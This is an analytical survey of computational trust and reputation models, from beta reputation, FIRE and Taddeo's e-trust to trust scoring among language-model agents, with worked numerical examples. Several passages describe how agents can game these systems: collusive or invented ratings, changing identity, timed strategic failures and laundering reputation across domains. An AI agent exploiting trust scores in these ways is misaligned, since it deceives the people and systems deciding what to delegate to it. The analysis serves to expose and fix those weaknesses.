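| Base rate | Prior weight | No record | 8 and 2 | 80 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

These choices hardly matter after 100 jobs, but after 10 they can determine whether A delegates to B. If A delegates only when its estimate is above 0.7, it would delegate to B with the settings in the first two rows but not with those in the last two.

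The base rate can partly come from data too. Jøsang suggests using the community's average score, so newcomers start with the reputation of the market they are joining. The operator can then raise or lower the base rate to make entry easier or harder.

The forgetting factor has no such default, and it continues to affect the estimate as the record grows. The next table uses the standard prior to show B's estimate if its two refusals came first or last.

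| Forgetting factor | Refusals first | Refusals last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

With a factor of 0.9, the weights of all past jobs add up to at most 10. The uncertainty therefore stays above about 0.167 even after 100 or 1,000 jobs, and A loses the main benefit of a long record. The estimate for a flawless trustee cannot exceed 0.92. A designer has to weigh this loss against a faster response to change. The right balance depends on how often trustees change, which the formula does not estimate.

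### Where the trustor's goals come in

None of these formulas includes utility or importance, so A's estimate for B is 0.75 whether the job is routine or urgent. Jøsang and Ismail let ratings from valuable transactions carry more weight, but that weight depends on the value of past jobs, not the job A is about to delegate.

In Jøsang's terms, the estimate is reliability trust, and A's goals affect only its decision trust. In a later article, *Trust Management in Online Communities*, Jøsang (2010) renames reliability trust "evaluation trust" and says that the decision also depends on the value at stake and the trustor's attitude to risk. For example, buying a lottery ticket for one euro takes very little evaluation trust.

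With Lo Presti, Jøsang proposed a formula for one such attitude. It gives the largest fraction of its capital that an agent would risk on a transaction:

Maximum fraction at risk = p^(c / G)

Here p is the estimated probability of success, G is the gain and c measures caution. If c is 1 and G is the utility of the job, A would risk up to 0.75² = 56% of its capital on the routine job and up to 73% on the urgent one. If delegating put 60% of its capital at stake, A would delegate only the urgent job. A's estimate of B's probability of success is 0.75 in both cases, so A can pass it on to other agents that do not share its deadline.

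The formula is only an illustration, and Jøsang gives no data for its shape or for c. He also describes a simpler rule by Manchala, a table that compares the cost of a transaction with the partner's history. The more expensive the transaction, the better the history must be before an agent stops verifying every step.

Since reliability trust is only a probability, Williamson's objection that "trust" adds nothing applies to it. Jøsang answers that economic theory explains how to weigh risks but not how to build a network that collects, processes and distributes the evidence, and he sees the value of trust management in building such systems. He defends the engineering without claiming that "trust" means anything more than an estimate and a decision.

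### Dividing trust by source

ReGreT and FIRE, two models for markets of software agents, divide trust by where the evidence comes from, whereas Castelfranchi and Falcone divide it by the qualities of the trustee. Sabater and Sierra introduced ReGreT in *REGRET* (2001), and Sabater extended it in his thesis. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt reused part of ReGreT in FIRE, which they describe in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (2006).

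| Source of evidence | Name in ReGreT | Name in FIRE | FIRE's default weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trustor's own dealings | Direct trust | Interaction trust | 2.0 |
| The trustee's role or group | System reputation | Role-based trust | 2.0 |
| Reports from other agents | Witness reputation | Witness reputation | 1.0 |
| References that the trustee presents | None | Certified reputation | 0.5 |
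| The trustee's associates | Neighbourhood reputation | None | None |

Agents use several sources because any of them may be missing. A newcomer has no past dealings to draw on and may not know any witnesses, but a trustee can still show it signed references from earlier customers. For role-based trust, the agent's owner writes rules, for example that it should expect complete honesty from a team-mate or slightly lower quality than agreed from an ordinary seller. Sabater calls it prejudice to judge a trustee by its associates, but he defends the practice for software agents because it gives them a reason to avoid dishonest partners.

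ReGreT also divides trust by aspects of the service. In one example, a seller's reputation is weighted 60% on product quality, 20% on price and 20% on delivery. An agent could distinguish B from C by treating acceptance and completion of jobs as two such aspects, but neither model requires this.

In FIRE, each rating is a number from −1 to +1, and each source gives a weighted average of its ratings, with more weight for recent ones. FIRE also calculates the reliability of each average, which rises with the number of recent ratings and falls if they disagree. The overall trust value is the average across sources, with each source weighted by its default weight multiplied by its reliability.

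If A rates B's completed jobs +1 and its refusals −1, and all the ratings are equally recent, interaction trust is 0.6. The reliability of that value is only 0.68 because the ratings disagree. C gets the same values. If B then presents eight +1 references from other customers, its certified reputation is 1.0 with a reliability of almost 1, and its overall trust rises from 0.6 to 0.71.

Huynh and colleagues gave this source the lowest weight because they expect trustees to present only their best references. FIRE's reliability formula works against that precaution. B left out every bad reference, so the remaining ones agree perfectly, and the formula gives them a higher reliability score than A's own complete record.

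### FIRE's main experiment

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers of the same service, of which 10 were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 unpredictable. Each use of a provider gave the consumer between −10 and +10 units of utility. One group of 500 consumers chose providers with FIRE, and another 500 used SPORAS, a centralised reputation system by Zacharia and Maes. A third group chose at random and did worst. The table shows the average gain per use for the other two groups.

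| Number of the interaction | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPORAS | 0.20 | 1.80 | 3.53 | 3.62 |
| FIRE | −0.16 | 2.30 | 5.06 | 5.53 |

FIRE's lead of about two units lasted for the rest of the experiment. Huynh and colleagues write that FIRE was ahead from the first interaction, but in their figures it overtook SPORAS only at the second. FIRE also needed less evidence. After 20 rounds, it used about 4 ratings per evaluation on average, while SPORAS used about 28.

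The researchers attribute the result to FIRE's separation of an agent's own experience from other agents' ratings. In their market, the quality of a service fell with the distance between consumer and provider, so a rating from a distant consumer could be honest and still misleading. SPORAS treated all ratings equally. The experiment therefore shows that separating sources helps when agents' circumstances differ, a condition the researchers built into the simulation. The result was similar in an earlier test with fewer bad providers and more unpredictable ones, where agents using FIRE gained about 40% more utility than those using SPORAS (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004, *FIRE*).

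References were especially useful at the start. By the tenth interaction, consumers with the full model gained 5.89 on average, while those without certified reputation gained 2.57. The researchers did not test role-based trust separately, because its rules depend on the application.

Huynh and colleagues set the weights according to their own view of how reliable each source is, not from data. They also chose how fast ratings lose weight (by half every five rounds), how many ratings an agent stores about each partner (ten) and how far it searches for witnesses. They call it a limitation that users have to set all of these by hand. In the example with B's references, giving certified reputation a weight of 2.0 instead of 0.5 would raise B's overall trust from 0.71 to 0.84.

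### False reports

All the agents in FIRE's experiments report honestly, which Huynh and colleagues admit is unrealistic for an open system. *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) classifies models by what they assume about cheating. It places FIRE among those that ignore cheating and ReGreT among those that allow for lies.

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just in time. Weighting ratings by the value of the sale would have helped against part of this scheme, since twenty small honest sales give a seller an estimate of 0.95 at full weight but only 0.75 if each counts for a tenth. But weighting does not stop friends from inventing expensive sales.

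False complaints are just as easy to make. If five invented customers each report ten failures by B, and A adds these to its own record without discounting, B's estimate drops from 0.75 to 0.15. If A discounts them, they have no effect, because A's belief in a source without a record is 0. But then honest newcomers have no influence either, and in a new market, where nobody has a record, no report would count.

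In the beta system, the centre discounts a report according to the reporter's own reputation, which is based on that reporter's transactions. But a seller who always delivers can still lie about a competitor. Jøsang later separated trust in someone to do a job from trust in them to recommend others for it, though he says practical systems rarely make this distinction.

ReGreT has two checks on witnesses. The first gives very low credibility to a witness who cooperates closely with the trustee. The second compares a witness's earlier reports with what the agent later experienced itself. The agent uses this comparison only if both it and the witness had good evidence, since a witness who admitted to being unsure has not lied. TRAVOS, another model that uses the beta distribution, also compares witnesses' reports with later experience. Both comparisons take time, because the agent needs enough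 experience of its own to compare with the reports. The check on relationships works sooner, but it requires a map of who cooperates with whom, and Sabater leaves open how an agent would build one.

Jurca and Faltings tried to make lying unprofitable instead. In their system, agents buy and sell reports, and those who report falsely gradually lose money. Huynh and colleagues note that this is guaranteed only for reports of 0 or 1 and may not hold for finer ratings.

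### Trustees that change

A trustee can earn a good reputation and then exploit it. Sabater and Sierra simulated a user who behaved reliably for 66 transactions, reaching a reputation of 2,400 out of 3,000, and then behaved like someone with a reputation of 720 for the next 134 transactions. ReGreT adjusted quickly because it used only the latest 20 ratings. A plain average of all the ratings would still be about 1,270 at the end.

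Forgetting has a similar effect in the beta system. If the system forgets nothing, a trustee with 25 good ratings returns to a neutral score after 25 bad ones. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the seventh bad rating takes the score below neutral.

In ReGreT's simplest version, a rating's weight is proportional to the time at which the agent recorded it, so a one-day gap makes less difference to the weights as time passes. Ratings from days 1 and 2 get weights of 1/3 and 2/3, while those from days 100 and 101 get almost equal weights. FIRE avoids this by calculating the weight from a rating's age.

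A trustee can also escape its record by returning under a new name. One with 2 good outcomes and 8 bad ones has an estimate of 0.25, but as a stranger it would get 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail assume that agents cannot change identity. SPORAS removes the incentive to do so by giving newcomers the lowest possible reputation. In subjective logic, a base rate of 0.1 would have much the same effect, since this trustee would have an estimate of 0.18 under its old name and 0.1 under a new one. Both approaches also give honest newcomers a low score.

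Forgetting also doesn't stop a trustee that knows the rules from exploiting them. Suppose A delegates whenever its estimate is at least 0.8, with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Once a trustee has a long, clean record, it can fail every twelfth job indefinitely without dropping below the threshold. The estimate doesn't overstate how often the trustee succeeds, because it completes 11 jobs out of 12. But the formula treats the next job like the earlier ones, and the trustee can choose to fail the one that matters most to A.

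## Taddeo's e-trust: trust as a property of a relation

The beta system turns a record into an estimate and treats the estimate as trust. In *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), Taddeo also has agents keep records, but she uses "trust" to mean that two agents can deal with each other with less effort and checking, which a good record makes possible. The paper is about *e-trust*, meaning trust in digital settings, and mainly about e-trust between artificial agents. In one example, a Predator drone's data-collecting system relies on a broadcast system to pass on the video without altering it or sending it to the wrong users.

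Taddeo begins with artificial agents because they are the simpler case. People decide whom to trust for economic, psychological and other reasons, and the weight of each reason varies. She holds that artificial agents have no mental states, feelings or emotions, so psychological criteria are irrelevant to them. A designer sets either their decision criteria or the rules by which they learn those criteria, so she concludes that a researcher can know exactly what the criteria are. This conclusion fits hand-written programs better than programs that learn from data. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, note that people can be unable to understand a machine-learning model even when they are free to inspect it.

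### The success ratio and its threshold

To judge whether B is trustworthy, A calculates the fraction of B's past actions towards a similar goal that succeeded. A counts B as trustworthy only if this fraction is above a threshold. Taddeo calls the fraction B's trustworthiness, though strictly it is only evidence of what B will do next time.

The ratio applies to one kind of goal, but B's record can come from dealings with anyone. A can therefore trust B at their first meeting if others have reported on B. If B has no record, the two can still interact, but without e-trust. Taddeo compares them to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who at first dealt with each other without trust.

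Either the designer fixes the threshold or the agents derive it from the average performance in the system. Taddeo puts it above the average, because rational agents look for the best partner. The threshold also has a lower bound, which depends on the risk and advantage for A of doing the job itself, because delegation makes no sense if it brings more risk and no more advantage.

In the delegation example, B and C each have a ratio of 8/10 = 0.8. Suppose A would succeed 60% of the time on its own, the average ratio in the system is 0.7, and the designer sets the threshold at 0.75. B and C both pass, for the routine job and for the urgent one. A has no reason to prefer either, so by the axioms of rational choice that Taddeo adopts, it picks one of them.

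A threshold above the average can exclude every candidate, even when all are reliable. If B and C are the only candidates, the average is 0.8, so the threshold must be higher than 0.8 and A trusts neither. A would also trust neither if each had completed 99 jobs out of 100.

The lower bound is also unclear, because Taddeo gives no formula for it. Suppose A would succeed 85% of the time but would spend effort worth 0.2. Doing the routine job itself is worth 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.225 to A. If failure brings no further loss, unsupervised delegation is better whenever the trustee's success rate exceeds 0.225/0.5 = 0.45. For the urgent job, the figure is 0.63. A bound that compares only success rates would be 0.85 and would exclude both candidates, even though delegating would leave A better off. If the bound includes the effort saved, it depends on the value of the job, so A's goals enter the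 model through the bound.

### What a second-order property is

A first-order relation holds between things, such as a conversation between two speakers. A second-order property belongs to the relation itself. If the conversation is quiet, the quietness is a property of the conversation, not of either speaker.

Taddeo describes a market in which software buyers and sellers negotiate. She writes a purchase with e-trust as

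T(P(A, B, g))

P is buyer A's purchase of a good g from seller B, and T is the e-trust that affects how the purchase takes place. E-trust makes the purchase easier because A does not first spend time looking for information about B.

Taddeo's definition requires that agent A has a goal and that agent B can perform an action that serves it. A must also choose to reach the goal through B's action and select B rationally, based on B's trustworthiness. The relation between them then has the property of minimising A's effort and commitment, and this property is e-trust.

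A saves the effort of doing the job itself and of supervising B. Taddeo later illustrated both savings with a conversation in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*. Alice tells Bob that the grocery store is closed. Bob trusts her, so he doesn't walk there to check or ask how she knows. Tomašev and colleagues recently proposed a way to make similar savings with AI agents. Agents with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention, while agents with low trust would face mandatory oversight and limits on the value of their transactions.

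Other theories treat trust as a relation between agents, T(A, B), that exists alongside the purchase. Taddeo objects that A would then trust B for any task. Anyone who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust that seller to be a good lawyer or astronaut.

This argument excludes only a two-place relation. The definition by Herzig and colleagues, which also names an action and a goal, does not imply that a seller can fly a spacecraft. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, includes the circumstances too. He lent his car to a friend with a new licence, who drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusts the friend to drive alone in the suburbs, but not in the city. Adding places to the relation therefore solves the problem Taddeo raises. Her formula contributes a focus on effects, because it makes trust a difference in how a purchase happens.

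### Goals without a mind

For Castelfranchi and Falcone, only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust. Taddeo keeps the goals but does not treat them as mental states. The buyer in her example has a list of goods and acts only to acquire them. She assumes that each agent can rank any two options, ranks them consistently, and chooses the option it ranks highest. A program can meet these conditions by using a table that gives each option a score.

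E-trust is goal-oriented because it is part of the agent's strategy for getting what is on the list. It is a property of the purchase, not an attitude in the buyer's mind. Taddeo still regards it as more than a label, because a purchase with e-trust takes less time and energy, and an observer can measure both.

### The resource equation

Taddeo uses these savings to measure the level of e-trust:

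y = (1 − 2x)³

Here x is the level of resources that A uses, from 0 to 1, and y is the level of e-trust, from +1 (full trust) to −1 (full distrust). The expression in brackets converts x to the scale of y, and the cube flattens the curve around the middle. The table also gives results for a power of 5.

| Resources used (x) | E-trust, power 3 | E-trust, power 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.328 |
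| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.512 | −0.328 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

The power has to be odd because, with a square, an agent that used all its resources on supervision would get +1, the same as one that used none.

Taddeo says that the power stands for other factors, such as the context, the trustor's needs and the urgency of the action, or more precisely for how friendly the context is. In a friendly context, agents are less exposed to danger and supervise each other less, so a given amount of supervision should count more heavily against trust. She therefore writes that the same resources correspond to a lower level of e-trust when the power is higher.

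This is true only when x is below 0.5. At 0.1, e-trust falls from 0.512 to 0.328, as she intends. At 0.9, it rises from −0.512 to −0.328, so heavy supervision in a friendly context indicates milder distrust, although her reasoning suggests it should indicate stronger distrust. At 0.5, the power makes no difference. To match her description, the curve would have to shift its neutral point, so that in a friendly context A would count as neutral after using, say, only a quarter of its resources.

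Taddeo gives no method for deriving the power from a context and no data favouring 3 over 1 or 5. The choice matters because, with x at 0.1, a power of 1 gives an e-trust of 0.8 and a power of 21 gives 0.009. It is also unclear why friendliness and urgency should affect the curve in the same way.

The value of x also depends on what total A's time and energy are divided by. Taddeo says that time and energy are objectively measurable, which is true, but she does not specify the total. If A spends six minutes checking a job that it could have done itself in an hour, the check takes 0.1 of that hour, and e-trust is 0.512. The same six minutes are 0.01 of a ten-hour working day, which gives an e-trust of 0.941.

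### Supervision as a measure of trust

Taddeo writes that the more an agent trusts, the fewer resources it uses for supervision. This makes trust sound like the cause, but her equation calculates trust from the resources used. If the level of trust is nothing more than a low level of supervision, then "A checks B less because it trusts B more" is circular.

The circle disappears if A's reason for not supervising B is B's record. A finds that the ratio is above the threshold and leaves B unsupervised, and e-trust is the resulting saving. This fits Taddeo's statement that trustworthiness justifies the absence of supervision. But e-trust then does not explain A's decision, and the model has no formula for converting a ratio, such as 0.8, into a value of x. A can use the model to decide whether to trust B, but not how closely to check B's work. The equation is more useful to someone who manages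 a system of agents and wants to find out which of them distrust each other, a use Taddeo suggests.

Even a manager could draw the wrong conclusion, because agents may check or not check for reasons other than trust. Ferrario and colleagues distinguish *simple trust*, a willingness to rely on someone without control, from *reflective trust*, a belief that someone is trustworthy. They define control as gathering or processing further information about the trustee's reliability. A tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to a hotel may have only simple trust, since the language barrier makes checking impossible. Two colleagues whose countries were once at war may each believe the other is trustworthy and still keep checking. The equation would give the tourist a high level of trust and the colleagues a low one.

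The delegation example has the same problem, because supervision reduces C's failures but not B's. Suppose that supervising C takes a fifth of A's resources and raises C's success rate from 0.8 to 0.95. If A supervises C and leaves B alone, its e-trust is 0.216 in C and 1 in B, although their records are equally good. The equation separates the two only because supervising B would not help. *How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) describes a similar case, in which the trustor does not monitor a trustee who forgets or ignores corrections, because the trustee is not trustworthy enough to make monitoring worthwhile.

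How much A checks also depends on what it could lose. Ferrario and colleagues argue that an assessment of trustworthiness should include the benefit of success, the harm of failure and the cost of control, as well as the probability of success. The next table applies this to C, with a supervision cost of 0.2. As before, failure harms A as much as success benefits it.

| Job | Expected value without supervision | With supervision, after costs |
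|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Urgent | 0.54 | 0.61 |

A should let C do the routine job unsupervised but supervise C on the urgent one. Ferrario and colleagues call an agent trustworthy if it has properties that give the trustor good reason to rely on it without control, so C is trustworthy for the routine job only. In Taddeo's model, C's trustworthiness is 0.8 for both jobs, but the level of e-trust falls from 1 to 0.216 when the job becomes urgent. Marsh's situational trust rises in the same circumstances.

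Loi and colleagues call Taddeo's model a forerunner of their own. They object that it does not explain how measures as different as monitoring and belief result in a pure number, and that its threshold is ad hoc. In their model, trust falls as planned monitoring rises, but only relative to what is at stake. One version amounts to this formula:

Trust = 1 / (1 + ln(S₁ / S₀))

S₀ is the expected value of relying on the trustee without monitoring. S₁ is the expected value with the planned monitoring, before its cost, and ln is the natural logarithm. Their example is Claire, a chief executive whose staff are working on a project. Success would earn $150,000 and failure would lose $100,000. Claire puts the chance of success at 60% without monitoring and at 86% if she spends $65,000 on it. The expected value rises from $50,000 to $115,000, and her trust is 0.55. If the project were ten times as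 large and the chance without monitoring were still 60%, her trust would be 0.89 if she planned to spend the same $65,000.

This model also has a free parameter, which Loi and colleagues set at 2 for Claire. At 1, her trust would be 0.43. They propose to estimate the parameter by asking the trustor how much she would trust the staff at two low levels of monitoring. Claire therefore has to put numbers on her trust before the formula can calculate it, but Taddeo offers no procedure for setting the exponent in her model. Loi and colleagues also avoid the circle, because they treat the result as a description of how someone relies on another, whatever the reason. Someone can have a high level of trust in this sense without believing that the trustee is highly trustworthy.

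### From artificial agents to people

Taddeo extends her definition to human trustors by making it less specific. A human trustor only has to consider the trustee trustworthy, not select it rationally. The relation must be advantageous to the trustor, but it doesn't have to minimise effort. The details depend on the case.

Taddeo illustrates this with two bank customers who let their banks pay their bills automatically. The rational customer has read reviews, had a good impression of an employee, and seen the bank pay every bill so far. The gullible customer picked a bank indiscriminately and would rather take a high risk than worry about whether it is trustworthy. She says both trust their banks but assess trustworthiness differently.

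The second customer fits the definition poorly, because it requires the customer to consider the bank trustworthy, and this one never thinks about whether it is. Ferrario and colleagues can describe this customer more easily, as someone with simple trust and no reflective trust. They agree with Taddeo that artificial agents need no psychology. In their terms, most trust between such agents would combine both kinds, since the trustor calculates how trustworthy the trustee is and has a programmed disposition to rely on it without control.

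People supervise machines less when they trust them, which can be dangerous. Taddeo later warned against "trust and forget", in which people stop noticing a technology until something goes badly wrong. Her example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of the black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. Taddeo considers it unfeasible to supervise every run of such a program, but she wants rules on transparency, human oversight and liability. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed for defining AI standards in cybersecurity say Oxford academics* (2019) summarises a similar warning from her and two colleagues that cybersecurity standards which rely on AI systems to perform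 as expected, with no monitoring at all, could expose users to new forms of attack.

### Whether a record is enough

Durante, in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* (2010), agrees that trust can apply to artificial agents but wants it to rest on more than results. Success ratings, he writes, "can hardly be associated with evaluations, motives, intentions". He proposes that the trustor rate separate features of the agent, such as its persistence and its ability to cope with unexpected situations, by how likely the agent is to have each one, how much it matters for the goal, and how well the trustor can check it. These ratings could distinguish B from C.

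Durante also argues that trust requires some uncertainty. If A could predict B's behaviour completely, A would merely be relying on B. Taddeo calls trustworthiness a "guarantee" of future behaviour, which Ferrario and colleagues also find implausible, since a trustor usually has only some degree of confidence that relying on the trustee will turn out well. This criticism applies more to Taddeo's wording than to her model, because a ratio of 0.8 leaves a considerable risk and she says that the trustor accepts a low risk of betrayal. The main disagreement is over an agent that never fails, since Taddeo would say that A has the best possible grounds for trusting it, whereas Durante would say that A is only relying on it.

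The success ratio can also partly replace motives. People may keep a promise because they fear the consequences of breaking it. Durante suggests that for an artificial agent, a sanction can be a drop in its success rate that reduces its chances of acting again. If B refuses one more job, its ratio falls to 8/11 = 0.73, below the threshold of 0.75, and A stops trusting it. B would then have to complete two jobs under supervision to get back above the threshold. This sanction gives B a reason to accept the job only if its designer built it to seek future work.

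## Trust among language-model agents

Taddeo assumed that a designer sets the criteria by which an artificial agent decides whom to trust. That is still true of many systems built from language-model agents in 2025 and 2026, where ordinary code calculates a trust score for each agent. In other systems, a language model assesses the other agents from what they have done, using criteria that nobody wrote down.

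### Scores that code calculates

*MiniRep* (2026) describes several places where such scores now appear. The ERC-8004 standard includes a registry for posting and retrieving feedback on agents, AWS Marketplace customers can rate agent products, and various projects compute scores from agents' behaviour. Most of these derive the score from an agent's history, as older reputation systems did.

Agents that work as a team often keep their findings in a shared memory, where two of them may write contradictory values in the same place. Under the usual rule the last write wins, so a wrong value can silently replace a right one. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) replaces this rule with a program that scores both claims and keeps the better one, without using a language model to decide.

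A claim's score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: how recent the claim is, how strong its evidence is, and how far the system trusts the agent that made it. Evidence strength can reach 0.90 for a database record but only 0.30 for an agent's bare assertion. The system ignores an agent's stated confidence. If the scores of two conflicting claims differ by less than 0.05, the system keeps both. Trust makes up a third of the score, so it can settle a conflict between otherwise equal claims only if the agents' trust values differ by at least 0.15.

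The trust value follows five rules:

- It is the number of correct claims divided by the total, counted separately for each domain, such as coding or medicine.
- An agent with no record in a domain starts at 0.5.
- For high-stakes decisions, the system uses the *Wilson lower bound* instead, which is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true success rate.
- While an agent is idle, its trust drifts back towards 0.5 and covers half the distance every 30 days.
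- A record in one domain never counts in another.

With p as the share of correct claims, n as their total number and z = 1.96, the bound is

Wilson lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson bound is 0.678/1.384 = 0.49 for 8 correct claims out of 10, and 0.738/1.038 = 0.71 for 80 out of 100. The plain ratio is 0.8 for both records and falls to 0.65 after 30 idle days. The beta formula gave 0.75 and 0.79, which are higher than the Wilson scores because the Wilson bound is deliberately pessimistic.

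The stakes therefore determine which statistic the system uses, while the record stays the same. If agent A required a value of 0.7, a trustee with 8 successes in 10 would qualify for the routine job, where its value is 0.8, but not for the urgent one, where its value is 0.49. In Marsh's formula, by contrast, an urgent job raised A's trust.

The system's treatment of refusals determines whether it separates B from C. If an agent declines to write to the memory, there is no claim to check, so B's record would be 8 out of 8. B's plain ratio would be 1.0 and its Wilson bound 0.68, compared with 0.8 and 0.49 for C. The system would rank B above C because it measures whether an agent's claims are right and ignores its unwillingness to write.

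The plain ratio is unreliable for short records. One correct claim raises a newcomer's trust from 0.5 to 1.0 and one wrong claim lowers it to 0, whereas the beta formula would give 0.67 and 0.33. The Wilson bound avoids the jump to 1.0, since it is only 0.21 after one correct claim. The drift towards 0.5 also helps bad agents, since one with a trust of 0.2 can reach 0.35 by doing nothing for 30 days.

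Jlassi and colleagues tested the whole program on three sets of conflicting claims. On the synthetic set, it chose a wrong value when a correct one was available in 12.7% of its decisions, compared with 23.3% under the old rule that the last write wins. But the program decided only 58% of the cases, while the old rule decided 97%. With every source's trust fixed at 0.5, the program's error rate was 15.5% and it decided only 33% of the cases, so the trust values improved both figures. On a set of real questions, the error rate fell from 12.2% to 3.9%, but trust did not contribute because every source had the same trust value. They estimated trust from training data before the tests, so the results do not show whether 30 days is a sensible half-life.

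### One score for each skill

In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026), Jlassi and colleagues divide trust by domain rather than by the trustee's qualities or the source of the evidence. They argue that agents on open platforms combine different models and tools, so one may be excellent at coding and poor at law. A single global score hides these differences, and sending every task to the agent with the highest score fails to use the specialists' strengths.

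The drawback is that each score rests on less evidence. An agent with 80 successes in 100 jobs has a Wilson bound of 0.71, but if those jobs and successes are spread evenly over ten skills, it has 8 successes in 10 jobs for each skill and a bound of 0.49. Letting evidence from one skill count a little towards another would help, but *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* shows that this also lets agents launder reputation. If evidence from other skills counts for a tenth, an agent with 80 successes in 100 easy formatting jobs could start reviewing contracts with the equivalent of 8 successes and 2 failures. The beta formula would give it a score of 0.75 instead of the 0.5 it should have with no record of reviewing contracts.

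Jlassi and colleagues don't let an agent carry any reputation from one domain to another, so an honest agent has to start again in every domain. The effect of their rule also depends on how the designer defines the domains. If "medicine" is one domain, an agent can still build its reputation on simple questions about vitamins and use it when answering a question about surgery.

*MiniRep* addresses another weakness of scores based on counting. It covers debates among several agents, in which each agent's reputation determines its influence on the joint answer. Agents that run on the same language model may well make the same mistakes, so agreement among five of them can be little better evidence than one agent's answer. Jøsang's warning about counting the same experience twice applies here too, although no agent has repeated what another said. *MiniRep* limits the influence of such groups.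 It also lets evidence from the current debate reduce an agent's influence, however good its reputation, which makes it harder for an agent to build a good reputation and then exploit it.

### Trust as a name for compliance

Jamshidi (2026), in *SGTO-MAS*, uses a trust score to select which agents in a pool should handle a request. After each job, the system updates the score as a running average:

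New trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × (compliance − risk)

Compliance measures whether the agent followed policy, reasoned validly, stayed within the limits on its tools and disclosed nothing it shouldn't. Risk is a weighted total of invented facts, unsafe tool use, leaked data and susceptibility to malicious instructions. If λ is 0.9 and an agent's trust is 0.8, a job with full compliance and no risk raises its trust to 0.82, while a job that scores 0.5 on both lowers it to 0.72. The system then scales the score down for agents with few interactions, so an agent with none gets 0, whereas Jlassi and colleagues would give it 0.5.

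Trust is clearly a metaphor here, since the score describes behaviour the designer wants and could just as well be called a "safety rating". No particular agent holds the trust, and no trustor's goal enters the update. The usefulness of an agent's answers hardly matters either, because the system records answer quality separately. In the delegation example, B might break no policy by refusing the job, while C's botched attempt could count as an invented fact. B would then have the higher score, for reasons that have little to do with whether A gets its job done.

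### Putting the definition in the prompt

Language models can also apply a theory of trust described to them in words. In a pilot study, *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) put a definition based on Castelfranchi and Falcone's into the instructions for four models. The models had to consider the trustee's willingness and competence, and also "safety" (the assurance that the trustee means no harm), which is not one of the seven beliefs.

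The models then read a series of invented conversations between a professor and Alex, who hopes to become his doctoral student. After each conversation, the models had to state both people's goals, assess the trust between them and suggest how to improve it. In the fourth conversation, Alex has missed a second deadline without asking for help. GPT-4o described the trust as strained, Alex as willing to improve, and the professor as now doubting Alex's ability to solve problems independently.

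The first author wrote reference answers for two of the conversations, and the researchers scored each language model from 0 to 3 on how well it agreed with those answers. For the fourth conversation, Llama 3.3 scored 3 on the overall level of trust but only 1 on both willingness and competence. Mixtral scored 3 on willingness and 1 on the overall level. A model could therefore get the overall level right and its components wrong, which suggests that it had not worked out the level from the components as the definition requires.

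The scores are a weak basis for ranking the models because they measure agreement with one person on two conversations. GPT-4o also credited the professor with advice he had not given. The prompt supplied the categories, so the study cannot show whether a model would distinguish willingness from competence without being told to.

### Learning which peer to believe

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested whether a model can work out which agents are reliable. The model gets a question, several peers' answers to it, and a transcript of their answers to earlier questions. The transcript does not mark which of those earlier answers were right, so the model has to judge that too.

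Zhou and colleagues trained small models with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good outputs, here correct answers. In preliminary tests, one peer was always right and another always wrong until the final round, when the two swapped behaviour. A model that relied on the peers' records should have followed the previously reliable peer to a wrong answer, but one small model's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It had learned to compare the peers' current arguments and largely ignored their records. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy was 48.7%, and it fell to 5.4% in a version where the model saw the peers' final answers but not their reasoning.

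Epistemic Context Learning forces the model to use the record by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the transcript and names the most trustworthy peer. In the second, it receives the new question, the new answers and its choice of peer, but not the transcript. Training rewards it separately for naming the right peer and for answering correctly. The separation of stages is essential. In one test, adding the reward for naming the peer to ordinary one-stage training lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model picked up clues from the current answers instead of the record.

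The main experiments used four peers and five earlier questions. In the harder version, all four peers ran on the same language model. One always argued for the correct answer, and the other three argued for wrong answers with small errors in their reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The next table gives the results of the harder version when the peers' reasoning was visible. A random guess would identify the reliable peer 25% of the time.

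| Model | Names the reliable peer, MMLU-Pro | Names the reliable peer, GPQA | Correct on MMLU-Pro without the record | With the record | With the record, if the reliable peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 98.9% | 50.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3-8B (trained) | 82.2% | 42.0% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
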